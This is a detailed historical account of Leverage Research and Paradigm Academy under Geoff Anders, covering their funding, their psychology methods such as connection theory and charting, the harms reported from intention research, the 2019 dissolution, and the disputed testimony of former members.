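# Leverage Research under Geoff Anders, from Leverage 1.0 and Paradigm to Leverage 2.0

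## How the original organisation was set up, funded and run, 2011 to 2019

Leverage Research is a small nonprofit research institute in the United States. Geoff Anders founded it in January 2011, three years after devising a theory of human belief and action that he called connection theory. For its first eight and a half years, the institute was at the centre of a larger group of people and organisations that studied psychology, coordination and research methods, mostly out of public view. Anders dissolved that group in June 2019, and a much smaller institute continued under the same name. Staff have since called the first project Leverage 1.0 and its successor Leverage 2.0. Leverage 1.0 includes the organisations that grew out of the institute, such as the training company Paradigm Academy. Members called the whole group "the ecosystem".

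Leverage drew many of its recruits from two neighbouring communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalists. Effective altruists try to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. The rationalist community formed around the online forum LessWrong, and its members care about better reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. Its institutions include the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills in workshops, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

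### Aims

In a history and FAQ written for the public, Leverage Research (2023) describes the original project as several ambitions pursued at once. Anders wanted an open research centre that would hire the most ambitious and thoughtful people available, put them in one place and let them choose their work. He expected this to produce knowledge faster than any other approach. In early 2011 and again a year later, some of his researchers also argued that understanding people better would let them improve themselves, which would in turn make them better at understanding people. The institute calls this a "stealth attempt" at a cycle of human self-improvement. Staff pursued both ambitions with an attitude they called heroic responsibility. They tried to take on as much responsibility for the world's problems as they could, and treated no problem as definitively too hard or out of scope.

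Leverage itself attributes many of its oddities to trying to be both an open centre and a stealth project, two aims that conflict.

Until June 2014 the researchers explored almost anything that might matter, from meditation techniques to drugs that might raise intelligence. They then settled on using psychology to help train people, and turned down an offer of a $10 million venture fund to test their ideas about project design. From May 2015 until the original organisation ended, staff mainly researched psychology, though they could still pursue other things.

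### Size and cost

The project had 45 people at its peak and took about 140 person-years of work, by its own close estimates. Leverage Research puts the cost at $3.8 million, but that covers only the nonprofit organisations. It says the for-profit ones paid for themselves. The headcount includes both, so the resulting figure of roughly $27,000 per person-year understates the cost of the whole enterprise. Most of the money came from a few technology entrepreneurs.

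In August 2018 an anonymous outsider had already tallied Leverage's resources and results in *Leverage Research: reviewing the basic facts*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. From public filings, the post counted $2.02 million spent by Leverage Research between 2012 and 2016, plus $310,000 by an associated body, the Institute for Philosophical Research. A later comment added $388,000 for 2017, bringing the total to about $2.7 million. That leaves about $1.1 million of Leverage's own total for 2011, 2018 and the first half of 2019, so the two counts are roughly consistent. The post also estimated more than 100 person-years of labour. A defender of Leverage objected that this estimate had no basis, but Leverage's later figure suggests it was about right.

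The dispute was over what Leverage had produced with the money. The author listed work on connection theory, help with the productivity of individual altruists, early thinking about which causes deserve priority and about risks to the EA movement, two EA conferences, and seven blog posts. The author also credited Leverage with CFAR's class on "goal factoring", though a CFAR employee replied that, according to longer-serving colleagues, CFAR had developed the technique independently. The author was writing partly because Paradigm Academy was about to host a new EA Summit, and the post advised effective altruists to be wary of attending.

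Anders answered in the same thread. He apologised for the lack of transparency and said that Leverage had tried to explain itself in 2011 and 2012, failed, and then decided to concentrate on research. He wrote that Leverage was friendly to EA but was not an EA organisation, that it did not ask individual effective altruists for donations, and that most of them would do better to donate and work elsewhere. He promised a fuller post for the following week, then edited his reply to say that his plans had changed and that people could email him or his staff.

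Anders did suggest that even if Leverage's research was worth nothing, and even after subtracting the work its staff would otherwise have done on EA projects, its contribution to building the EA movement would make it compare well with an average charity. He gave no numbers, but a commenter guessed that movement-building took up about 3 per cent of Leverage's time. If so, and if more than 3 per cent of its staff would otherwise have worked for EA organisations, Leverage had taken more from the movement than it gave. That conclusion assumes that an hour of movement-building is worth the same as an hour of any other EA work, and an hour spent starting the movement's first large conference may well have been worth more. But Anders's test was also easy to pass, since he conceded that on his own assumptions a donor should fund movement-building directly. The case for Leverage therefore had to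 rest on its research, which hardly anyone outside could see.

Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2018 and joined Leverage in 2019, wrote in a November 2019 post that most people should conclude that they do not know whether Leverage 1.0 was a good use of resources. She was optimistic herself because of internal material that most people had not seen.

### Teams, recruits and housing

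Researchers could start projects and organise them as they saw fit. Teams changed so often that for the first few years people inside the organisation had trouble keeping track, and in 2014 they began to post team names and members' photographs on the wall of the main conference room. Hesketh-Rowe thought "research community" a better description than "research organisation", because visitors and informal collaborators worked alongside salaried staff and no central management directed the research. In a comment under the 2018 tally, she said that work in the early years included experiments with sleeping in several short stretches a day, and studies of the collapse that led to the Dark Ages, the beliefs of a particular Christian sect and the origins of Newtonian physics.

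This freedom was a matter of principle, but Leverage Research concedes that the decentralised structure was also partly a way to work around Anders's weakness as a manager. By its account, he could raise funds, recruit and drive research forward, but had little management skill or experience.

Despite this looseness, Leverage hired selectively. It looked for people who would persist against opposition, adapt to large changes in their worldview and thrive amid intellectual disagreement. These criteria excluded many talented candidates, and those who met them often lacked useful skills and experience, so staff frequently had to learn their jobs from scratch. Leverage recruited actively, sending people abroad and searching communities that seemed promising. An anonymous critic complained in 2018 that staff went to EA events with lists of people to approach, and Hesketh-Rowe confirmed it. She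 also confirmed that Leverage and Paradigm had charted some potential hires, meaning that staff drew diagrams of their beliefs and goals. According to Anders, staff did this at the person's request and never shared the contents without permission.

Many members lived where they worked. Anders wrote in 2018 that new hires typically spent a few months in the main building before moving out, and that fewer than a third of staff lived there at the time. A friend of several members, writing pseudonymously on LessWrong in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), remembered that perhaps half of them lived in the building, an apartment complex near Lake Merritt in Oakland, and that newcomers were particularly encouraged to. A former employee replied that the arrangement had only made it easier to relocate from the East Coast, and that nobody seemed to mind when they moved out soon afterwards.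 Encouragement may have varied between recruits. The institute acknowledges that staff worked long hours and that some had little life outside work to fall back on.

### The information policy

From April 2012 until the end of the project, members worked under a series of policies on what they could tell outsiders. Leverage Research says the reasons were privacy and the risk of misuse. Its researchers did not know how hard it would be to start a self-reinforcing cycle of human improvement, or how powerful such a cycle might become, and they worried that someone might use the results to do harm. They relaxed the policies over the years as they came to think the risks were smaller.

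Hesketh-Rowe gave a more mundane explanation in 2019. She wrote that some work did seem dangerous to share, but that staff often just preferred doing research to writing it up, and the longer they put off explaining their ideas, the harder it became. Both accounts may be true, but neither covers the removal of material that Leverage had already published. Leverage took down writings on connection theory, a long-term plan and an early version of its website, and had the site removed from the Wayback Machine, the public archive of old web pages. When a reader of her post pressed her about this, Hesketh-Rowe answered that people had read the plan as a forecast or as a sign of something sinister, and that Leverage had found the reactions hard to manage. She called the removal a mistake that had only made people more curious.

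Accounts differ on how strict the policy was. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* describes an agreement that forbade publishing almost anything, and reports that someone was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated subjects. The former employee who replied to that post described signing a milder agreement, which allowed personal blogs and let people share training techniques piecemeal, but required permission to publish the organisation's research online or take on a long-term coaching client. Leverage loosened its rules over time, so the two accounts may describe different versions.

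The institute also had to maintain secrecy while constantly recruiting. Staff needed to tell promising outsiders enough to interest them without letting the information spread, and the institute admits that this was extremely confusing, above all to the communities it hired from.

### Leverage, Paradigm and Reserve

The main organisations were legally separate. Leverage Research was a research nonprofit, and Paradigm Academy was a for-profit company that raised venture capital, trained individuals and helped start-ups get going. Anders ran both. He wrote on the EA Forum in 2018 that people in the two organisations coordinated closely, and that he expected to hand Leverage to someone else eventually. Paradigm built its training on Leverage's research and gave Leverage practical support in return.

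Staff moved between Leverage and Paradigm. In 2019, one commenter reported that at least 11 of the 13 Paradigm staff with LinkedIn profiles had worked for Leverage or its allies. The 2018 tally had described Paradigm as Leverage's successor and alleged a longstanding plan to switch to new names if the old one became too great a liability. Hesketh-Rowe denied there was such a plan. Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who had questioned Anders in the thread, concluded that the second name was not a dodge, because the two groups did different work, but that they shared so much staff and culture that it was reasonable to judge Paradigm by Leverage's record.

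Reserve, a cryptocurrency venture, was more loosely connected to Leverage. Former Leverage staff launched it, and commenters in 2018 named the investor Peter Thiel and the exchange Coinbase among its backers. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* says that members of the ecosystem founded Reserve partly to fund Leverage and Paradigm. According to Hesketh-Rowe, by November 2019 Anders ran only Leverage and Paradigm, and the other organisations from Leverage 1.0 were independent.

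### Effective altruism and AI safety

Leverage helped build the EA movement before the movement had much central organisation. It founded THINK (The High Impact Network), an early network of student and local groups, and ran the EA Summits of 2013 and 2014. Anders describes the 2013 summit as the first large EA conference. Its speakers included the philosopher Peter Singer, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who funds work on risks from AI (Hesketh-Rowe, 2021, *Updates from Leverage Research*). Leverage then handed the series to CEA, which has run it as EA Global since 2015. Leverage was also on friendly terms with the rationalists. It hosted a large LessWrong gathering in Brooklyn in February 2012 and lent CFAR volunteer instructors for more than a year.

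Leverage's leaders had goodwill towards EA but disagreed with other EA organisations about strategy. They thought these organisations worried too much about the movement's reputation and about growing too fast. They decided that nobody else would give movement-building enough priority, so they pursued it independently, through conferences and with allies who also favoured growth. Hesketh-Rowe later apologised for this on Leverage's behalf and called the approach too adversarial.

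Leverage's link with AI safety was weaker. Hesketh-Rowe lists the subject among its early research interests, but by mid-2014 the researchers had ruled out artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking) as a focus because they judged it too risky. The institute's account lists it with intelligence-raising drugs and sleep experiments as a possible route to large gains in ability. This suggests that the researchers were deciding not to pursue such systems, rather than judging efforts to make them safe.

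Funders concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) gave Leverage some money. Leverage Research reports $8,000 in 2013 from one person who also donated to MIRI, and grants between 2018 and 2020 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The EA Forum's topic page, *Leverage Research* (2023), puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total at $80,000 as of June 2022, and cites a grant round from the first half of 2020, after Leverage 1.0 had ended. Leverage Research says that its fundraising nonetheless caused substantial anxiety among rationalists, who saw it as a competitor for their donors. The known sums are too small, compared with a budget of $3.8 million, to make Leverage 1.0 an AI safety project.

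### The Pareto Fellowship

Competition for staff caused more trouble than competition for money. Leverage hoped its work for EA would do good directly and also help it find staff, and by its own account EA leaders sometimes lost candidates to it. It gives the example of the Pareto Fellowship, a CEA programme in the summer of 2016 to which Leverage and Paradigm contributed staff time and other resources. According to Leverage, the programme was very successful, participants reported very positive experiences, and Leverage hired 4 of the 18 fellows.

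A former fellow described the programme differently in the discussion under *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. The fellows, mostly of undergraduate age, lived in Leverage's building for about three months, took a series of trainings and then applied them in a project with a mentor. Most of the training was based on Leverage's ideas, but it also included condensed versions of workshops from CFAR and from 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. Some fellows, perhaps most, didn't learn that Leverage was involved until they arrived. The former fellow thought parts of the programme amounted to psychological and social experiments without anyone's informed consent. They also believed most of the group had found it really useful in some ways and "weird and sketchy and maybe harmful" in others.

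Complaints about the fellowship began at the interview stage. One applicant, working from notes made straight after the call, wrote on the EA Forum that two interviewers spent about 25 minutes teaching belief reporting, an introspective exercise for testing what one believes, and had the applicant try it. They then asked for an unbroken stream of thought about the future of humanity and ended the call without asking any follow-up questions. The applicant felt humiliated and manipulated. A second applicant had gone through the same exercise and objected to being asked for so much vulnerability while trying to make a professional impression.

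Leverage's account and the fellows' can be reconciled. People can enjoy and benefit from a programme even if its organisers leave out something important, and four hires from a group of 18 support the former fellow's remark that it felt like a bit of a recruiting drive. The hires do not excuse the failure to disclose Leverage's role. A student deciding whether to spend a summer in another organisation's building, learning its psychological methods, would have wanted to know that the organisation was looking for staff.

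CEA shares the blame, since the fellowship was its own programme. A CEA representative told the former fellow that CEA counted the fellowship among its mistakes because senior managers had not supervised it closely enough, and apologised to participants and applicants who had found it misleading or harmful. Another reader then asked why CEA's public list of errors did not mention Leverage, and CEA later posted a revised text. Weak supervision is plausible because CEA's *Our mistakes* lists five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019. CEA did not run the fellowship again in the same form because it cost too much per participant for the changes of plan it produced. A critic in the discussion of *Red teaming CEA's community building work* (2022) names Pareto among the programmes whose evaluations CEA had publicly promised and then postponed.

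## The psychology research and the breakup of 2019

Leverage's psychology research began with connection theory, which Anders drafted while studying for a doctorate in philosophy. According to the theory, people have basic goals and act to achieve them. Even a habit that looks senseless or harmful would therefore serve some goal, and someone who identified that goal could try to change the habit. Leverage's researchers spent years using the theory to diagram one another's beliefs. From 2017 some of them turned to nonverbal communication, and the conflicts that followed helped end the project.

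### What connection theory claims

Anders (2024), in *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research*, restates the theory as six rules:

1. Beliefs change so as to explain a person's sensations. They move towards coherence with nearby beliefs rather than with everything the person believes, and they change only where the person pays attention.
2. A person always believes that their basic goals will come about.
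3. Basic goals do not change.
4. A person has exactly the concepts that appear in their beliefs.
5. People act according to what they believe will happen.
6. What a person intends is part of what they are attending to.

The second rule, the most surprising, implies that people will cling to a false belief if giving it up would leave them with no way to reach a basic goal. Anders derives two other sources of irrational belief from the first rule. People may reconcile a belief with closely related ones but not with more distant evidence, or they may never look at the evidence.

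Anders admits that the rules do not explain when emotions arise or where attention goes. Failing to explain emotions is a large gap in a theory meant to help people change. *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, a fact-checked 2026 investigation by Laurenson, quotes a former researcher who remembered emotion being taboo as a technical concept. Laurenson is a journalist who is close to several former members.

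A single exception would refute the rules, but exceptions would be hard to recognise because nobody can observe a basic goal directly. If someone's basic goal seemed to change, a researcher could always conclude that the earlier diagram had identified the wrong one. Anders reports that his team found no violations. He also predicts that later researchers will come across apparent counterexamples and find, on brief examination, that they are not real ones, though anyone who expects that result is likely to reach it.

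### A charting session

Charting was the main way of applying the theory. Leverage Research illustrates it with a sample chart of one mental structure that can lie behind negative self-talk. Invented answers to the questions Leverage has published can show how a session on the same problem went.

The researcher asks the person to name something they do, and the person says, "I call myself stupid when I make a mistake." The researcher asks what is good about that, and the person says, "It makes me more careful." The researcher then asks what is good about being careful, and the person says, "Other people will go on respecting me." The questions continue until they reach a basic goal, which in this case might be respect itself. The researcher draws the answers as what Leverage called a white chain, a column of white boxes joined by arrows, with the action at the top and the basic goal at the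 bottom.

The white chain shows the purpose of the self-talk, but not why the person relies on insults to stay careful. So the researcher asks whether the person can be careful without insulting themselves. If the person believes they cannot, the answer goes in a gray box, and the researcher asks the same question about whatever that ability seems to require. The gray chain records what the person feels powerless to do. Most researchers found this part the hardest.

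Researchers check the answers with belief reporting, which aims to separate what people believe from what they merely endorse. While intending to tell the truth, the person says aloud, "I can be careful without insulting myself." Often they then try saying the opposite. If the words come smoothly and seem to resonate, the researcher counts the statement as a belief. Hesitation, a shrug or a feeling of resistance counts against it.

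The researcher then tries to change a belief at the top of the gray chain, perhaps by discussing times when the person was careful without self-criticism. If the chart is right, the self-talk loses its purpose and should stop. The researcher repeats the belief reports and watches for the predicted change in behaviour. Anders treats causing such a change as the best test of a chart. A full chart had 150 to 950 boxes and at first took about 40 hours to make, though researchers later cut this to a few hours.

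The belief reports are the weak point in this procedure. People hesitate over statements they disbelieve, but also over statements that are embarrassing or badly worded. Someone who has just spent an hour being talked out of a belief knows which answer the researcher hopes for. Anders writes that researchers could sometimes change a person's belief reports just by changing their own intention, although he thinks this is fairly easy to spot when the beliefs are conscious. A lasting change in behaviour is better evidence if someone other than the researcher and the subject can confirm it.

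### Early objections

Rationalists were sceptical of connection theory from the start. *A Critique of Leverage Research's Connection Theory*, a LessWrong post from September 2012, argued that the evidence for the theory was weak and that the theory conflicted with established psychology. Leverage's primary researcher on the theory replied that this scepticism was reasonable, since the published evidence came from preliminary work that Anders had done alone and the real research programme had not begun. Leverage planned to learn to apply the theory well enough to design a test that would yield high-quality evidence.

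In the discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked what the theory predicted that mainstream cognitive science did not. Anders answered, roughly, that it made no distinctive general predictions, but that a detailed map of someone's beliefs allowed good predictions about that person. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who builds a detailed model of one person will predict that person well, whether or not the theory behind the model is true.

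This objection is strong, because a therapist who had never heard of connection theory would probably also make good predictions after asking someone about their goals for 40 hours. A fair test would give the same interviews to people who know the theory and people who do not, then compare their forecasts. Leverage does not appear to have published such a comparison.

*Connection Theory Has Less Than No Evidence*, a 2014 LessWrong post, drew on a critique by the blogger Alyssa Vance, who had complained that Leverage's paper counted as successes several predictions that a reader would not normally judge correct. A Leverage employee replied that she was criticising an obsolete document, but Leverage had not replaced it with a better one. When Gaensbauer (2019) linked to the same 2011 document in *Evidence for Connection Theory*, a reader asked whether Leverage still endorsed it.

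Hesketh-Rowe replied for Leverage that November. She said staff had thought of connection theory as a paradigm in the sense of the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, a framework worth investigating, and did not consider it literally true. She agreed that the evidence was too weak to justify believing the theory at the outset, but argued that this was no reason to abandon the research.

That is a reasonable defence of exploring an unproven idea, but it is hard to reconcile with Anders's summary five years later. He writes that simple rules describe most, if not all, of the human mind, and most of his rules are reformulations of connection theory. If Leverage now treats the theory as a finding, it should provide the evidence that critics asked for in 2012.

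### The training programme and its results

Leverage Research chose training over the venture fund, then spent a year checking its assumptions before committing. Between 2015 and 2019 staff developed what the institute describes as hundreds of models, techniques and practices, many meant to make people better at improving themselves.

New employees began taking a course called Basic Training in 2015. According to Laurenson, they studied connection theory, the organisation's history and summaries of its earlier research. They also did a secrecy exercise in which existing staff withheld certain information and the trainees, who lived in the same building, tried and failed to discover it.

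Leverage's team created Paradigm Academy the same year, partly to offer investors a return. Paradigm planned to take a share of its trainees' future income. In 2017, Anders promised Peter Thiel that within three years the group would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at a discipline. The ecosystem broke up before the three years had passed.

Some people seem to have benefited from the methods. Laurenson interviewed an early employee who had felt very uneasy walking past strangers. The employee and a colleague traced the feeling to beliefs about how society labels people as creepy. After they argued through these beliefs, he felt a wave of relief and became less anxious in public. A researcher who had had incapacitating headaches since childhood charted her beliefs about them in 2016. Eight years later, she said the headaches were much better and no longer made her lose days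 at a time. Other members used charting to improve their scores in a computer game that depends on fast reflexes.

Anders makes the broader claims in his summary that people could learn dramatically faster and become "substantially smarter", and that efforts to help with everyday psychological problems were generally very successful, though some problems took years. He gives no measurements and acknowledges that past data cannot support the claims solidly enough. He offers them for future researchers to confirm or refute.

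Leverage had not run controlled trials earlier because it was looking for very large effects. A colleague told Laurenson that, around 2014, Anders had asked him to imagine a pill that made him float off the ground for five minutes, twice in a row, and then asked whether he would need a randomised trial to believe that it worked. The colleague concluded that researchers looking for effects that large can do without such trials.

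The argument works for levitation because people don't normally float and anyone in the room can see it happen. Anxiety and headaches come and go without treatment, and people who have put hours into a remedy tend to think it helped, so even a large improvement needs a comparison group. This would have been easy to do for the game scores, since the players could have compared charting with the same number of hours of practice.

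No outside researcher appears to have published a test of connection theory, charting or belief reporting. The evidence for them still consists of testimonials and Leverage's own summaries. The methods may well have helped some people, but nobody has shown that they work better than ordinary attentive conversation.

### Kaufman's critique

In a 2022 post, Jeff Kaufman asked why Leverage's researchers were so sure they had made important discoveries. He had read the connection theory paper and four later reports by Anders, three on how groups reach consensus and one on raising intelligence. He found nothing in them as original as the work insiders described, and thought the most likely explanation was that the breakthroughs had not happened.

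Kaufman blamed the lack of outside feedback. After connection theory got a poor reception, he argued, Leverage stopped treating publication as a way to learn whether its ideas were any good. Its members lived and worked together, developed their own vocabulary, and came to feel that outsiders lacked the background to judge their work. They moved faster as a result, but could no longer tell whether their work was new or useful. Kaufman did not think they were poor thinkers. He believed that capable people often do useless work without good feedback, and saw the same problem in much AI safety research around 2015.

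Leverage staff corrected errors in his draft but still rejected his conclusion. Their general defence was the one Hesketh-Rowe gave in 2019, that research takes time to write up. Leverage Research has also acknowledged that it documented its work badly. To write up one old method, staff had to search more than forty documents and interview people about what they remembered.

Poor records offer an innocent explanation for the lack of publications, but they also support Kaufman's main point, because a group that cannot easily reconstruct its own experiments will struggle to tell which of them worked. Anders and Kaufman bet $100, to be paid to charity. Anders wins if, by October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on research from before 2019 has at least 100 citations from people who never worked there. Citations measure influence rather than truth, but a discovery that founds a new field of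 psychology should easily attract that many.

### Intention research

The research that did the most damage to Leverage began with alternative medicine. In 2015 a funder introduced several members to an energy healer, and some enrolled in her two-year course, which cost about $10,000 each. In 2017 the same funder sent a teacher of bodywork, a form of therapeutic touch. Laurenson reports that members were sceptical of both teachers until they experienced demonstrations. One recruit felt as if he had woken from a month's sleep and found he had lost his tolerance for caffeine.

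Bodywork also seemed to solve a research problem. While charting, researchers kept finding areas of the mind that the subject's attention slid away from and that belief reporting could not reach. They tried having one person chart a subject while another touched the subject's body and described what they sensed. According to Anders's summary, some people learned to "read" others' attention and beliefs this way, and later to do so without touch. He concedes that these readings were less accurate than belief reports and that learning to make them could be deeply disturbing.

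The proposed explanation, set out in Leverage's 2022 paper *On Intention Research*, is that people constantly exchange subtle nonverbal signals, and that their expectations about what will happen partly determine which signals they send and receive. The researchers called these expectations intentions. Many of them concluded that nonverbal communication was at least as expressive as speech. The paper also reports that the research caused psychological and psychosomatic harm and sharply increased social tension.

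The modest version of this idea is plausible, since people pick up a great deal from posture and tone of voice. Anders goes much further. He suggests that people may in effect know each other's schedules subconsciously, which would explain apparently meaningful coincidences, and that the theory can explain the Evil Eye.

The evidence falls well short of that. One sceptical colleague proposed a simple experiment in which a reader would say whether someone was standing on the other side of a wall. He told Laurenson that people brought him examples instead, and that he could always think of another way they might have got the information. He still believes they were investigating something real.

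Leverage's usual checks were less strict. Researchers asked the subject whether a reading seemed right, or compared it with the subject's chart. When two readers disagreed, they looked for a preconception that might be distorting one reading and tried to remove it. The readings then became more alike, but this would also happen if one reader had persuaded the other.

### How the project broke up

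Laurenson reports that by 2016, well before the crisis, recruiters were telling candidates that the psychology techniques appeared to have side effects, including shaking, severe depression and paranoia. As bodywork spread, staff began to use "emergency" for episodes in which a colleague might scream or convulse and need hours of help.

On July 4, 2018, one of the most skilled practitioners called a meeting about safety. Colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes to her list of ill effects, and she recommended slowing down. She told Laurenson that Anders then rebuked her for making others less willing to experiment. Anders explained that he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. Money may also have played a part, because bodywork demonstrations impressed funders.

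Later that year some members came to believe that harmful mental contents, which they called intention objects, could pass from one person to another like an infection. Former members remember the months that followed as the "Intention War". One group told a member that he was unknowingly passing on these objects and asked him to stop seeing a friend; he left the group instead. He compared the situation to a dispute between someone who believes in germs and keeps a distance as a sensible precaution, and someone who doesn't believe in them and takes the distance as an insult. Representatives of the main groups met to share information and agree on terms, but the groups never settled on a common theory.

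By early 2019 several researchers had stopped reporting some of their work to Anders or to other teams, and several groups were looking for their own funding. Anders says a conversation in mid-2019 with a leader of the psychology work, who seemed worn down and miserable, led him to decide on the breakup. On June 30 he called everyone together, told them that the ecosystem "had ceased to fulfill its function", and wept as he took the staff photographs down from the wall.

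Leverage Research says that people received one month's notice and, in some cases, a little money to tide them over. Until they had to return their keys, many did not expect the dissolution to last. Some groups kept using the building until the lease ended in early 2020.

### Why it broke up

The first public explanation of the restructuring came in 2019 from Hesketh-Rowe, who had not belonged to the original project. She wrote that Leverage needed more central direction, but that its teams had developed their own cultures and plans and many staff had joined for the freedom. Her account left out intention research.

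Leverage Research has since said it believes three things contributed to the breakup: weak management, a breakdown of coordination as teams grew more independent, and the unexpected effects of intention research.

Leverage's former head of operations published a history in December 2021 under her first name, Cathleen, and it is the most useful check on this list of causes. She remains proud of the research, so she had no obvious motive to exaggerate the failures. She describes spending years trying to get colleagues to work toward the same goal when they may not have agreed that a shared effort was needed. She also found them far less conscientious than her plans for the project required. Her account supports the first two causes and suggests that both problems began before intention research.

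Cathleen also points to a cause that Leverage leaves out, which is that members depended on the project for friends, income, personal growth and their hopes of improving the world. She argues that conflict gets worse as more of people's plans depend on one organisation. The training added to the strain, because a disagreement about work can easily turn into one about someone's psychology when colleagues also act as each other's therapists. She recalls close collaborators turning against her without explanation, and hints that her trainers had formed negative views of her psychology.

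The institute's claim that coordination was going well until the end of 2017 is also doubtful. Laurenson describes open hostility between Anders and the bodywork teacher before then. Late in 2017, a researcher copying files for her work set off a security alert and was suspected of stealing them. Intention research did not create these tensions, but it made them much worse.

The difficulty of the subject was only part of the reason for the damage. The practitioner who called the July 2018 meeting had seen the danger and proposed a remedy a year before the breakup. Anders told Laurenson that his own reasoning worked less well during this period, perhaps because of the psychological experiments. Leverage had given a great deal of influence to one man who was experimenting on himself, and no one there had the authority to stop him.

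### What became of Paradigm

Leverage Research and Paradigm Academy survived the dissolution of the collaboration, and Anders kept both. In late 2019 a LessWrong commenter, in *What happened to Leverage Research?*, put the remaining staff at about four for Leverage and seven for Paradigm, counting Anders in both. Hesketh-Rowe wrote that Paradigm was continuing its existing business. Paradigm also handled Leverage's operations under contract and trained Leverage's staff, and the two shared a management team.

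Paradigm reissued its charting manual in October 2022, four years after the first edition. By January 2023 Leverage Research was calling Paradigm a "former sister organization", which could mean that Paradigm had closed or only that the two had separated. Neither seems to have announced a closing date. Many people who had worked on the psychology programme became independent coaches, and some now teach versions of its methods to private clients.

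## What former members reported and how the leadership answered

In September 2021, more than two years after the breakup, an anonymous LessWrong user posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. It listed things that people close to Leverage supposedly all knew but nobody had gathered publicly. Anders was then looking for funding in a new field, and the author kept meeting people who dealt with him without knowing this history. Within about three months, three former members had written long accounts and Anders had publicly apologised.

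### The anonymous post

Besides describing the shared building and the restrictive publishing agreement, the author said that Leverage expected members on its payroll to have charting sessions with a "trainer", who both judged their job performance and acted as their therapist. By the author's account, members understood that they were signing up as guinea pigs for experiments on their beliefs and on the group itself. They thought Leverage was the only organisation with a workable plan for saving the world, and many of them ranked Anders among the best theorists alive. The author said the group's stated purpose was to develop better theories of human behaviour and civilisation, build up power, and then "literally" take over American or global government so that humanity would coordinate better.

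The author had heard conflicting reports about charting. Outsiders who had sessions with a Paradigm coach said it helped them greatly. Some people who did a lot of it inside Leverage said it left them dissociated and fragmented, and that they had found this hard to reverse.

The author saw these as signs of a "high-demand group", a term they considered more specific than "cult". But they did not try to judge whether Leverage had done more good than harm. They knew former members who felt severely harmed and others who thought the project deeply worthwhile.

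All of this was second-hand. The author had befriended a few members between 2016 and 2018 and reported no personal harm. At least three former members looked over the post and said it matched their experience. The author kept the claims general so that nobody could trace them to a particular person, but this meant readers could not tell whether several people had seen the same thing or one person had told the others.

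Some readers objected to calling such claims knowledge. In response, the author removed the word "facts" from the title, relabelled the list as common knowledge "among people I know", and agreed that a whole circle of people can believe something misleading or even basically false.

### A former employee disagrees

The most detailed rebuttal came from a former employee, also anonymous, who answered the list point by point. This person had enjoyed working at Leverage, found the training useful but "unflashy", and came away with less social anxiety. They had discussed their work with an outside counsellor without feeling they were breaking the information policy. A second former employee wrote in to agree.

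The former employee disputed the post's account of trainers, saying that training was optional, that members could choose or avoid particular trainers, and that trainers did not evaluate anyone's performance. The former employee made an exception for two small groups they had not belonged to, where members probably were expected to train each other. Hesketh-Rowe, replying officially for Leverage Research, also wrote that nobody had ever had to be charted, either for their work or to be hired. A commenter answered that individual trainers had created a strong expectation whatever the policy was, and that charting was a usual part of hiring.

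The dispute is mostly about practice rather than written policy. Leverage confirmed in 2018 that it charted some potential hires, and a candidate who wants a job may find it hard to decline an optional session with the people offering the job.

The two sides disagreed less about experiments than it seemed. The former employee had not joined to be a test subject and had opted out of group experiments several times. Still, Leverage's researchers did much of their psychology work on one another. It is unclear how freely everyone could refuse, since one person's refusing without trouble doesn't show that others could.

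The claim about taking over governments is the weakest on the list. The former employee called it false and described the mission as improving the world through social science. A former Pareto fellow who read Leverage's long-term plan in 2016 remembered a proposal to train capable people with good values for positions of power, where they would act independently of Leverage. A former Paradigm trainer said members used "world-saving" as a deliberately campy phrase. But a commenter who had visited Leverage in 2014 recalled that the plan aimed at global coordination and at making bad governments impossible. The author was apparently right about the scale of the ambition, but nobody in the exchange produced evidence of an attempt to seize power.

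The same visitor found a gap in the rebuttal. The former employee had felt no pressure to believe that Leverage was the world's only hope or that Anders was a great theorist, but the post was about what many members believed. The visitor asked whether other staff had said such things. The former employee did recall that Anders's leadership became a central topic in the final year, because members were criticising him for failing to resolve conflicts.

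One commenter with friends at Leverage thought that dozens of people had probably had a roughly fine time there, while at least a handful had described something much worse, in some cases "cultic abuse". Her account fits most of the testimony. The mistreatment was unevenly spread, so someone could have worked at Leverage for years and never seen it. The former employee also knew at least two colleagues with seriously negative experiences, and tended to believe reports of harm. The poster came to think that the list might describe one part of the organisation during one period.

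The favourable accounts were not a neutral sample either. The former fellow disclosed that a friend at Leverage had asked whether he wanted to share his experience. A philosophy professor who defended Anders as respectful and open-minded in discussion disclosed that he was an old friend of Anders and had talked with him about writing something. Neither disclosure gives much reason to doubt what the two men wrote, but people with bad memories of Leverage were unlikely to receive the same invitation.

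### Leverage's first replies

Hesketh-Rowe also published a post that September, describing early Leverage as a place of bold optimism and good intentions. She regretted coining the labels "Leverage 1.0" and "2.0", which she now thought distanced the institute too much from work it should be proud of. She hoped that publishing the old research would vindicate the people who had done it. She acknowledged that some practices of close-knit communities turn out to be harmful. She invited readers to question her and Anders at an online open house on October 2.

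In her official reply, she asked anyone who had suffered ill effects from psychological techniques to write to the institute. Leverage was preparing to release belief reporting and basic charting to the public. It considered both generally safe but wanted to include warnings. A commenter replied that the people worst affected might expect Leverage to use their information to defend itself and discredit them.

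Hesketh-Rowe, the institute's human resources representative, told another commenter it was "totally plausible" that some people had had pretty bad experiences, though she had not personally heard of any specific case. That may just be because she joined only in 2019. But it also shows how little an organisation can learn by waiting for complaints, since a detailed one appeared in public about two weeks later.

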